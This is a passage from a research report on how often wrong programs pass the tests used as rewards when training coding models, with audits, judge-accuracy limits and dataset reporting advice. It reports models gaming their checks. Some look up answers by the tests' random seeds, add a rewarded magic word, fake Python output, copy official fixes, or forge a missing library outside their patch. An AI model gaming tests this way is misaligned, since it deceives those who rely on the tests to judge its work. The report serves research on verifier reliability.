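Some disagreements probably come from ambiguous task statements rather than misread code. In one dispute about a test, the issue reported that the medical-imaging library MONAI mishandled arrays with no dimensions, but it demonstrated the cause with a plain integer. One model family accepted a fix that handled only arrays. The other required the integer to work too, since the issue showed it failing. Adding judges might produce a majority in such a case, but it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the task statement.

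#### What the bounds become after the human check

The earlier bounds of 26.1% and 63.4% assume that every confirmed false positive is incorrect and every patch labelled correct is correct. To test these labels, two of the researchers judged 15 of the confirmed false positives and 15 of the patches labelled correct, without seeing the models' verdicts. One researcher found 10 of the false positives incorrect and the other found 12. Each also found one of the patches labelled correct to be incorrect.

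If those fractions hold for all the patches, the first researcher's count implies that about 323 of the 484 patches labelled false positives are really wrong, along with about 45 of those labelled correct. The lower bound then falls to 20%, or 23% by the second researcher's count, and the upper bounds become 57% and 61%. A cautious estimate is therefore that roughly a fifth to three fifths of the passing patches are wrong.

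Even this range is uncertain, because 10 out of 15 is compatible with a true fraction from 38% to 88%. The researchers may also have missed real regressions, as people reading code often do. But a script can show a real difference that doesn't matter, so 26.1% isn't a strict lower bound, even though a script supports every case in it.

Human review of a random sample of the undetermined patches would narrow the range. The 172 that both models called incorrect are worth sampling separately, because many of them may be incomplete fixes that the rule could never confirm.

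### When running the code would settle the question

Rajan measured how often a judge correctly decides whether a test "blocks" a wrong patch, meaning that the test passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong one. The tests came from an attempt to repair weak test suites, in which a model wrote new tests meant to reject known wrong patches. The judge read each test and voted three times (once in one variant) on whether it blocks the patch. Rajan ran each test on both patches to check the judge's answer.

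Over four runs, the judge returned 92 verdicts that a test blocked its patch. Running the code could settle 61 of these verdicts, of which 31 (51%) were right. In 14 of the 30 wrong verdicts, the test failed on the gold patch, so it would have rejected a correct solution. In the other 16, the test passed on both patches and blocked nothing. Even if all 31 unsettled verdicts were right, only 67% of the 92 would be correct.

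Three of the runs first discarded tests that failed on the gold patch. In those runs, 26 of the 42 settled verdicts (62%) were right, compared with 5 of 19 (26%) in the run without this filter. In the unfiltered run, the judge marked 7 of 8 weak test suites as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

The experiment is small, and its attacks, tests and verdicts all came from one model family. The tests came from Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model, and a current judge might do better. But there is little reason to use a model as the judge here, since running a test on two patches is more reliable and usually takes only minutes.

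### What a judge can add

A language model judge is much more useful for deciding whether a difference matters, which running code can't show. In Rajan's SWE-smith audit, Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, both patches and the outputs for the 169 patches that differed on an input from the issue. It classed 60 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The harmless patches differed in things like ordering, formatting or random draws, which a strict comparison of outputs would have counted as errors.

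One of the wrong patches recognised the random seeds that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. Another removed the check that requests for login tokens use an encrypted connection. A reader who knows what the code is for will see the danger at once, even if neither the issue nor the tests mention it.

In Rajan's design, the judge could only clear a patch that the scripts had already flagged. This limits false alarms, because the judge can't report a false fault in a patch that behaves like the reference, but it also can't catch anything the scripts missed. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, starting with possible faults that models flagged and keeping those that a script confirmed. Each design finds errors that the other may miss, so an auditor with enough money can use both.

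Clearing flags still takes judgement, and models judge differently. A second reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see the first verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and called another 32 wrong. A fresh copy of Opus agreed with the first review on 90% of a random sample of 40 patches. That shows the instructions give fairly repeatable results, but all three reviewers come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

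Language models can also review more patches than people can. At ten minutes per patch, two people would each need about 309 hours to read all 1,854 SWE-Gym patches. Zhang and colleagues put the model cost of their whole audit at a minimum of $1.30 per task, and that audit also checked every task for tests that reject correct fixes. A team could afford to repeat such an audit for each new version of a policy.

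### How many careful labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference, like the two-stage audit, combines a judge's many verdicts with a few careful labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. Let *b* be the share of programs that are correct and *A* the share on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If *A* is at least 0.5 but no higher than *b*, then the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth is at most one half:

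*ρ*² ≤ 1/2

With *n* careful labels and any number of the judge's verdicts, the best unbiased estimate is about as precise as one from *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) careful labels alone. Under this condition, that number is at most 2*n*, so the judge can at most halve the number of careful labels needed.

In an audit of passing programs, a judge can easily meet this condition. If 90% of the programs are correct, a judge that calls everything correct is right 90% of the time. Any judge with an error rate of 10% or more therefore saves at most half of the labels. The best judge with an error rate of exactly 10% would catch every wrong program and raise one false alarm for each, so half of its flags would be right. Even with this judge, 100 careful labels would be only as informative as 180 without it.

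A judge only slightly more accurate than the condition requires doesn't help much either. One that catches 60% of wrong programs and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones is right 91.5% of the time, yet adding its verdicts to 200 careful labels would give only about as much information as 280 careful labels. Adding DeepSeek's yes-or-no verdicts on its own programs would be equivalent to having about 2% more careful labels.

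A judge's high agreement with the true labels doesn't guarantee a small bias either. If 5% of programs are wrong and a judge is right 95% of the time, it may miss every wrong program and report 0%, or catch them all, flag as many correct ones, and report 10%. Dorner and colleagues also measured how much a judge could reduce the number of true labels needed for multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. The reduction stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

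This matters most for the strongest models, which have no clearly better model to judge them. As a policy improves, more of its passing programs are correct, so a judge needs higher accuracy to meet the same condition. If the remaining errors also become harder to spot, the judge's accuracy may fall. An auditor should then expect to need as many careful labels as before, to within a factor of two.

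The limit applies to simple random samples, and sampling the programs to label group by group can do somewhat better. The limit also assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task, but Dorner and colleagues point out that some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding one input on which a program fails can be easier than writing a program that works on all inputs, so a judge that can run code may have this advantage, but only for errors that a script can expose.

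## Measuring before training and during it

An audit of the starting model measures the share of passing programs that are wrong before training. Training makes rewarded programs more common, including wrong ones, so this share may rise, fall or stay the same. Published experiments include an example of each outcome, and much of the difference seems to come from the kind of error the tests make.

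### Random and persistent errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 different wrong programs for a task, each equally often, and the checker has a false-positive rate of 20%. If the checker errs at random, every wrong program has a 20% chance of earning the reward each time the policy writes it. Wrong programs earn 0.2 on average and correct ones earn 1, so training still favours correct programs, but more slowly. In one experiment that Zhang cites, randomly flipping up to 15% of the verdicts did little harm.

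Suppose a test suite always passes the same 20 of 100 wrong programs and always fails the other 80. If its errors were random, the policy would gain nothing by swapping one wrong program for another, but here it gains reward by switching from the 80 to the 20. If it eventually produces only those 20, the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 100% without any change in the tests.

A wrong program that passes the tests still earns the same reward as a correct one. GRPO, which most of the training runs below use, compares several programs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three of eight programs pass, the average is 0.375, and each passing program scores 0.625 above it whether it is correct or not. Wrong programs receive all of the reinforcement only when no correct program in the group passes.

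### Training one model on two test suites

Zhang tested what this does in practice on MBPP. After the audit of 16 programs per task from the untrained model, Zhang trained two copies of that model on the same 250 tasks with the same settings. One copy received its reward from the original tests (about three per task) and the other from the extra MBPP+ tests (about 105 per task). Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the pair of runs with five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang used the same procedure on two other models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters.

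The audit before training predicted well which tasks would later reward flagged programs, which pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. On the 77 training tasks where the audit had found at least one flagged program, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang also ranked the tasks by their flagged share before training and by their flagged share of reward during training. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed it (0.79), and the correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70.

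Part of this agreement may come from faulty extra tests, which flag correct programs both before and during training. The correlation therefore shows that the audit predicts flags, but it is weaker evidence of how well the audit predicts wrong programs.

During training, the original tests rewarded about 59% of rollouts, and 15% of those were flagged. Zhang also describes 8.82% as a share of rewarded rollouts, but that figure fits the other numbers only as a share of all rollouts.

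### Deciding which flagged rollouts were wrong

Zhang first tried to settle this with small samples. In a blind reading of 24 flagged programs, 8 verdicts depended on the tests rather than the program. In a second sample of 20 programs classified as wrong, closer inspection overturned 6 of the classifications. Zhang then wrote rules for individual tasks, stating which failures to excuse and why, signed them by hand, and applied them to all 2,821 flagged rollouts.

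| Task | Problem with the extra tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find the longest run of capital letters | The reference has a bug and returns 0 for "Aaa", where the right answer is 1 | 48 of 102 tests expect answers that a correct program doesn't give |
| Compute a sum of squares from a whole number | Three inputs are decimals | All 97 flagged rollouts excused |
| Remove names that start with a small letter | The reference also requires the remaining letters to be small | Programs that follow the statement fail 38 of 111 tests |
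| Check whether brackets balance | One input is an empty string, which the statement doesn't cover | 60 of 81 flagged rollouts failed only this test |

The first set of rules left 68.84% of the flagged rollouts classified as wrong. Later versions lowered this to 59.91% and then 47.57%. Each new rule excused more failures or none, so the share could only fall, and another round of searching for faulty tests might lower it again. The 47.57% confirmed wrong made up about 7% of all rewarded rollouts.

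The 47.57% figure is still uncertain by about 12 points either way, because the flagged rollouts cluster by task. Training with more seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the same tasks keep producing flagged rollouts. Thirteen tasks were among the 20 with the most flagged rollouts in all five runs.

For the other two models, Zhang reports wrong shares of 45.37% and 62.78%, with margins of only one or two points. Those margins include variation between seeds but not between tasks, so the two estimates only appear to be far more precise than the main result. Zhang checked the 62.78% figure least thoroughly.

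### What training changed

The flagged share of reward hardly changed during training. For the main model, it was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. It stayed flat for Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly for deepseek-coder-1.3b. Zhang then trained these two models in new 800-step runs, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The Llama runs were too noisy to rule out growth, since a four-point rise would have gone undetected about 63% of the time.

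The reward could have made wrong programs more common, because in 11.9% of the groups where the main model had at least one passing program, every passing program was flagged. But the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models for 11 recurring errors and kept those that passed only the original tests. For 9 of the 11 errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' flagged programs. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to look for new ones.

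Zhang then used the extra tests to grade both copies of the main model on 292 held-out tasks. The copy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss below 1.5 points as small, and the result meets that standard.

Both copies learned little, however. Their scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, about a third of the average gain. The loss could also be larger on tasks with weak tests. On 47 such held-out tasks, the copy trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the other copy, but deepseek-coder showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

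The experiment can't show what would happen with larger models, longer runs or longer programs. A stronger policy writes different wrong programs, and the tests may accept more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weaker generator's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger one's. Zhang's results therefore support using an early audit to find weak suites, but they don't justify assuming that a weak suite is harmless.

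### Strengthening the tests in SWE-Gym

A different team, Zhang and colleagues, ran a similar comparison on repository tasks. They turned the scripts that had exposed false positives into new tests. A new test had to accept the gold patch and every passing patch that the audit hadn't counted as a false positive. This left 493 tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks. Many tasks with false positives got no new tests, usually because the gold patch was the only passing patch available to check that a test was fair.

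The team trained Qwen3.5-9B for 80 steps with and without the new tests, using three seeds for each condition. On the 143 tasks, the model trained with the new tests earned about 13 percentage points less reward throughout training. Stricter tests lower the reward even if the policy stays the same, so this drop alone is not evidence of what the policy learned.

To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues used the new tests to regrade patches saved from two of the runs that had not used them. This lowered the reward by 13.2 points in one run and 14.5 in the other, so nearly the whole drop came from stricter grading. In the two comparisons, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them.

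False positives also stayed about as common as before training. In a random sample of 300 passing patches from training, 87 (29.0%) were false positives, compared with 26.1% for the starting model under the same rule. This difference is not evidence of a rise, because the margin of error on the 29.0% is about 5 points and would be wider if it accounted for patches from the same task. In the runs without the new tests, those tests would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the 143 tasks throughout training.

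The new tests, which were based on the starting model's mistakes, rejected 55% of that model's false positives but only 25% of those sampled during training. About half of the false positives in the training sample were on tasks without new tests, and the new tests rejected roughly half of the rest.

Held-out scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between seeds. These benchmarks use their original tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so a policy could have stopped writing some false positives without its score changing.

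Liu and colleagues did see a held-out gain with stronger tests, but they trained for longer than the SWE-Gym experiment did and strengthened the tests on every training task rather than about a quarter of them. Either difference could explain the gain, but so could chance, because the comparison rests on single runs. Liu and colleagues caution that their two reward curves mix the effect of stricter tests with that of a different policy. Grading saved rollouts with both sets of tests, as in the SWE-Gym experiment, would separate the two effects.

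### When the rate climbs

In both experiments with natural errors, the rate stayed roughly where it started. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, got very different results by building errors into a checker. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and used an exact checker to track the true error rate at every step. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers, or rejecting 50% of correct ones, slowed training but hardly affected the final result.

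Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so rewards barely varied, the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy stopped improving.

Another checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with the exact checker. When the word was "python", they learned to write text that looked like Python code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

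The false-positive rate at the start didn't predict which of these would happen. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the starting rate, but the result after training was worse. The outcome depended more on how often the starting model already used the rewarded pattern, and on whether answers with that pattern were more or less accurate than the rest.

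These results are consistent with the flat rates on MBPP and SWE-Gym. The injected errors probably spread so much faster because a magic word earns the reward on every question, whereas a gap in one task's tests earns it only on that task, and the policy has to find a different wrong program for the next one. Code rewards can also have faults that work across tasks, such as a checker that accepts printed text as if the function had returned it. Auditors should treat these as much more dangerous than their starting rate suggests.

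Liu and colleagues found that a policy can quickly adopt a shortcut that works everywhere. In one run, the share of rollouts that looked up the official fix grew from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, which added 0.30 to the average reward. A copied fix is correct, so these weren't false positives, but exploitation of a general fault in the tests could spread in the same way.

The reward curve won't show whether a model is exploiting the test suite's errors. In simulations from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the acceptance rate rose along with the share of answers that exploited the verifier's errors, while the share of correct answers eventually fell. Corrections based on an audit helped only to the extent that the audit had covered those errors.

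### Re-measuring at checkpoints

An auditor can follow the rate during training with these steps:

1. Before training, fix the version of the test suite, the second check and a random set of tasks, and measure the starting model.
2. Save checkpoints often at first. In the arithmetic experiment, a first checkpoint at step 100 would have missed the entire rise.
3. At each checkpoint, sample the same number of programs per task with the training settings.
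4. Draw a random sample of the passing programs and apply the second check. Review some of the programs it clears, so that its sensitivity and false-alarm rate describe the current policy.
5. Compare the results task by task with the starting model, resampling whole tasks to get an interval for the change.
6. Read the confirmed false positives together, looking for a pattern that appears on many tasks.
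7. If the tests change during training, grade saved rollouts from before the change with both versions.

Step 3 should include tasks that training no longer uses. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks from training once they were solved. On a sample of these tasks, their smaller model scored 0.95 at step 350 but only 0.85 at step 500. The training reward couldn't show this decline because it no longer covered those tasks. Rollouts from training are already available to audit, but they come only from the tasks still in use.

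The auditor should report both the false-positive rate and the share of passing solutions that are wrong. As the policy improves, the false-positive rate can rise while the share of wrong passes falls, as with the weak and strong models compared earlier.

An auditor needs to check about 900 independent programs at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 15% to 20%. Using the same tasks at both checkpoints usually lowers that number, and sampling many programs from few tasks raises it.

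A strong policy also makes the false-positive rate hard to estimate, because it produces few wrong programs. If 99% of 2,000 sampled programs are correct, only 20 are wrong, and if 2 of those pass the tests, the rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) describes a related problem for learned scorers that each judge one part of a task. As the policy masters that part, its new samples contain fewer failures to test the scorer on. An auditor who uses a model judge as the second check should therefore keep known wrong programs from earlier checkpoints and run every new version of the judge on them.

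If the rate climbs, the second check can supply the reward instead of the test suite on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their exact checker. Using it on one step in ten mostly prevented the stalls, but it had to be used on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the models kept using the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning, so the faulty checker's false-positive rate rose to 100% even where accuracy recovered.

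## What an RL dataset should report about its tests

Most teams that train on a public dataset will never audit its tests, so they depend on what its builders publish. For two large collections of repository tasks, the main text of the paper gives no false-positive rate. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, each with a test that fails before the reference fix and passes after it. Model judges also screened the issues for clarity, and the builders checked such judges against human labels on 1,699 issues. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the issues a judge flagged as unclear were unclear, but the judge flagged only 10% of the unclear issues. The main text gives no similar figures for wrong patches that pass the tests.

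Each SWE-rebench V2 task also carries warning flags set by a model. One record in *SWE rebench V2*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, has six flags. The paper names three of them, which mark tests coupled to unrelated code, tests that expect unstated names, and issues that rely on outside links. None of these three would show that a test suite is too weak.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for bad tests among those a model had written to choose between patches on SWE-bench Verified. On a few problems, up to 10% of those tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. They did not check the tests in their own 8,135 training tasks. Outsiders later did so in the Arctic-SWE search, which found weak suites on more than a fifth of the tasks it covered in both R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2.

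Three other datasets come with measurements: SWE-Gym-Verified, CodeContests+, and HARDTESTS, which the *HARDTESTGEN* team built.

| Dataset | Rate given | Programs checked | Second check | Interval | Per-task results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | None | None | None | None | Warning flags, none for weak tests |
| R2E-Gym | None | None | None | None | None |
| SWE-Gym-Verified | Wrong share of passes, 26.1% | 1,854 patches from one model | Two models and a script | None | Verdicts and scripts |
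| HARDTESTS | Wrong share of passes, 0.8% to 44% | 10 programs per problem from each of three models | Official tests or online judge | None | None |
| CodeContests+ | False-positive rate for each problem | Up to 100 wrong human submissions per problem | Original contest verdicts | None | Both error rates |

The missing intervals matter most where a rate describes a single problem. Wang and colleagues included problems with as few as 10 wrong submissions. If the tests reject all 10, the published false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

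The HARDTESTS range runs from GPT-4o on the easiest problems to a small Qwen model on the hardest. For the Qwen model, *HARDTESTGEN* has an average precision of 79.21%, which is the unweighted mean across four difficulty levels. The share of passes that are wrong therefore averages about 21%, ranging from 5% on the easiest level to 44% on the hardest. Because a weak model passes mostly easy problems, the wrong share of all its passes is probably well below 21%.

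### Existing standards

Benchmark developers can already follow the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published for tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Under it, developers should verify their test cases, for example by hand, and measure test quality with an objective metric such as code coverage. If they can't remove a weakness, they should show how much it affects the results, which they may estimate from a sample. The team scored ten popular benchmarks. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation, and none met every reporting item.

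Code coverage is a poor guide to false positives because it records which lines ran, not whether a test checked the result. The three leap-year tests in the first example run every line of the wrong program. The checklist also doesn't specify which rate to publish. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) answers the checklist in two paragraphs. They cover run-to-run variance, baselines and an auditing agent that the team validated against human judgement, and the main gap they report is the lack of a human baseline. These disclosures are useful, but a builder could make all of them without reporting how often a wrong answer passes.

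*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes questions for anyone who releases a dataset to answer, including whether the data contain errors, who will maintain the dataset, and where to find corrections. The questions suit the record-keeping part of an audit, but the paper gives no method for measuring a test suite.

STARD, a 30-item medical standard for studies of diagnostic tests, is a closer model. The test suite corresponds to the diagnostic test, and the second check corresponds to the more reliable examination that doctors compare it with. Researchers who follow STARD must report whether they recruited patients at random, how they handled unclear cases, and whether the examiners knew the test result. They must also give a table of test results against true conditions, with confidence intervals.

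That table has a row for patients who tested negative, which most code audits lack because they examine only passing programs.

### Headlines that mix several errors

Several audits of coding benchmarks have produced percentages that readers could mistake for false-positive rates. OpenAI published two in 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* in February and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired the benchmark that the July audit had criticised.

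| Work | Headline | Out of | Tasks with tests that are too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | At least 59.4% flawed | 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | None reported |
| OpenAI, July | About 30% broken | 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 4.1% or 9.4% |
| Dan and colleagues | 66% repaired or dropped | The same 731 tasks | 4.7% |

The February audit covered tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one pylint test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the task description, and another 5.1% had other problems.

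Both main groups are false negatives. The choice of tasks makes this almost inevitable, because false positives appear on tasks that models pass. That choice also means the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes on 74% of the tasks their base model never solved, but on only 20% of those it sometimes solved.

The July audit did look for weak tests. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which investigator agents and engineers then reviewed separately. The agent review, in which a researcher made the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249. OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. Of these, only low-coverage tests let a wrong patch pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault on 9.4% of the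 benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so on 4.1%.

#### What the SWE-Bench Pro repair changed

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, which left 642. Two model-led audits had flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours per flagged task. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

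About half of the 480 changes concern the grading setup, such as scripts that ran out of memory on correct patches. Another 141 concern requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions didn't state. Insufficient tests were the main fault in only 34 tasks. In one, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The team's engineers did not write new tests, so the team dropped 33 of these tasks and added an assertion to the other.

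The repair probably missed many weak suites. The audit for untested behaviour compared the instructions, tests and reference patches without running anything. Rajan's search ran wrong patches against the tests and found 23 vulnerable tasks in a sample of 100 from the repaired benchmark. Claude Opus 5 now resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, but that score doesn't show how many of its patches are correct.

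### What to report

The failures of published audits suggest nine things that a dataset's builders should report:

1. The counts behind the rate, and what it is out of: wrong programs, passing programs, tasks or rewards. If it is an average, they should say what carries equal weight.
2. The version of the tests and of the grading software. Dan and colleagues saw agents forge a missing software library outside their patch. The patches passed in the agents' own workspace and failed the same tests in a clean copy.
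3. The model, prompt and sampling settings, the number of attempts per task, and how the auditors chose which programs to check. Later papers quoted AlphaCode's 60% without the model or the sample of 50.
4. What counted as wrong, which second check decided it, and that check's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Different rules for judging differences probably explain much of the gap between the two DeepSWE audits.
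5. The undetermined share, so that readers can work out upper and lower bounds.
6. How often the tests reject correct programs. On more than 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests, Wang and colleagues found that the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones. Judged by false positives alone, those suites would look excellent.
7. An interval, and whether it treats programs or whole tasks as independent.
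8. A verdict for every program checked, with the program and any counterexample. Users can then drop weak tasks, apply a stricter definition of "wrong" or dispute a verdict.
9. The date of the audit and a list of later corrections. A survey still cites Rajan's original figure for SWE-bench Verified, which Rajan has since lowered.

The second check's error rates are the hardest item to supply, but an estimate from even a small, carefully labeled random sample would be far more informative than none.

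### A worked report for SWE-Gym-Verified

Of the repository datasets above, SWE-Gym-Verified comes closest to reporting everything on this list. The table's entries for the nine items come from the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Item | Given | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 484 of 1,854 distinct passing patches wrong (26.1%), on 224 of 432 tasks | The false-positive rate and the share of rewarded rollouts |
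| Tests | Final tests for every task, in versioned records | |
| Programs | Eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on each of 512 tasks | The other 575 released tasks, and other models |
| Second check | Two models call the patch incorrect and a script shows a regression | Sensitivity, and any count of incomplete fixes |
| Undetermined | 37.3% | |
| Correct programs rejected | An audit of every task, and a recheck of 79 cleared tasks that found 2 more with such a test | |
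| Interval | | An interval for the 26.1% |
| Per-task results | Every verdict with the evidence from running the code | |
| Date | Labels from 19 to 21 October 2026 | Snapshot dates for the two judging models |

The largest gap is the 575 tasks that had no check for false positives. "Verified" in the dataset's name refers mainly to a check for false negatives, in which two models rated every test assertion that might reject a correct fix. The paper explains this, but a user who knows only the name could easily assume that the tests also reject wrong patches.

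A reader can partly fill in two of the missing items. If the 1,854 verdicts were independent, the margin of error on the 26.1% would be 2 percentage points. Patches for the same task are not independent, but no task has more than eight of them, so this can increase the variance at most eightfold, and the margin should be at most about 6 points. Anyone with the released verdicts could compute a proper confidence interval by resampling tasks.

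Estimating the false-positive rate requires more guesswork. The base model passed the tests in 49.8% of its attempts on these tasks. Suppose the tests reject no correct fix and the distinct patches are representative of all passing attempts. The formula for *b* then gives a false-positive rate of about 21% if every undetermined patch is correct, and 39% if every one is wrong. The first assumption is more plausible here than for most datasets, because the team had already repaired or removed the tasks where it found tests that reject correct fixes.

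The human check covered only 15 of the confirmed false positives. The two researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 across all the patches they labelled, but a longer human review would still improve this report more than a review by another model.

### The costs of disclosure

Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on models to audit 2,265 tasks, or at least $2,900 in total. At that price, auditing all 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would cost about $42,000 or more. A builder who only wants an overall rate could audit 500 random tasks for about $650 or more, so there is little excuse for publishing no rate. Users who want to drop individual weak tasks, however, need the full audit.

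Other second checks need different resources. Wang and colleagues ran programs more than 300 million times on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores to measure the CodeContests+ suites. For repository tasks, the scarce resource is usually skilled readers' time, as the 404 hours spent on SWE-Bench Pro suggest.

Publishing the results carries a risk, because a list of weak tasks with wrong patches that pass their tests also shows how to cheat. In its February audit, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. On a Django task whose tests required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 and added it. A model trained on published counterexamples could recall a wrong patch in the same way.

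Secrecy probably protects a training set less than it protects a benchmark, though. The tests and reference fixes are often already public, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not need a list of weak tasks to find wrong patches that pass. A policy can also come across such patches during ordinary training. Secrecy would deny the people who choose the training data the information they need to avoid rewarding those patches.

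Builders can reduce the risk by strengthening or dropping weak tasks before they publish the verdicts. Dan and colleagues similarly described the ways agents had cheated and released the countermeasures with the benchmark. For tasks that stay weak, builders can publish the counts and a warning flag but keep the wrong patches and scripts in a password-protected archive. Other auditors could still open the archive and check the rate. OpenAI recommends password protection for benchmarks, along with canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find a file and filter it out of training data.
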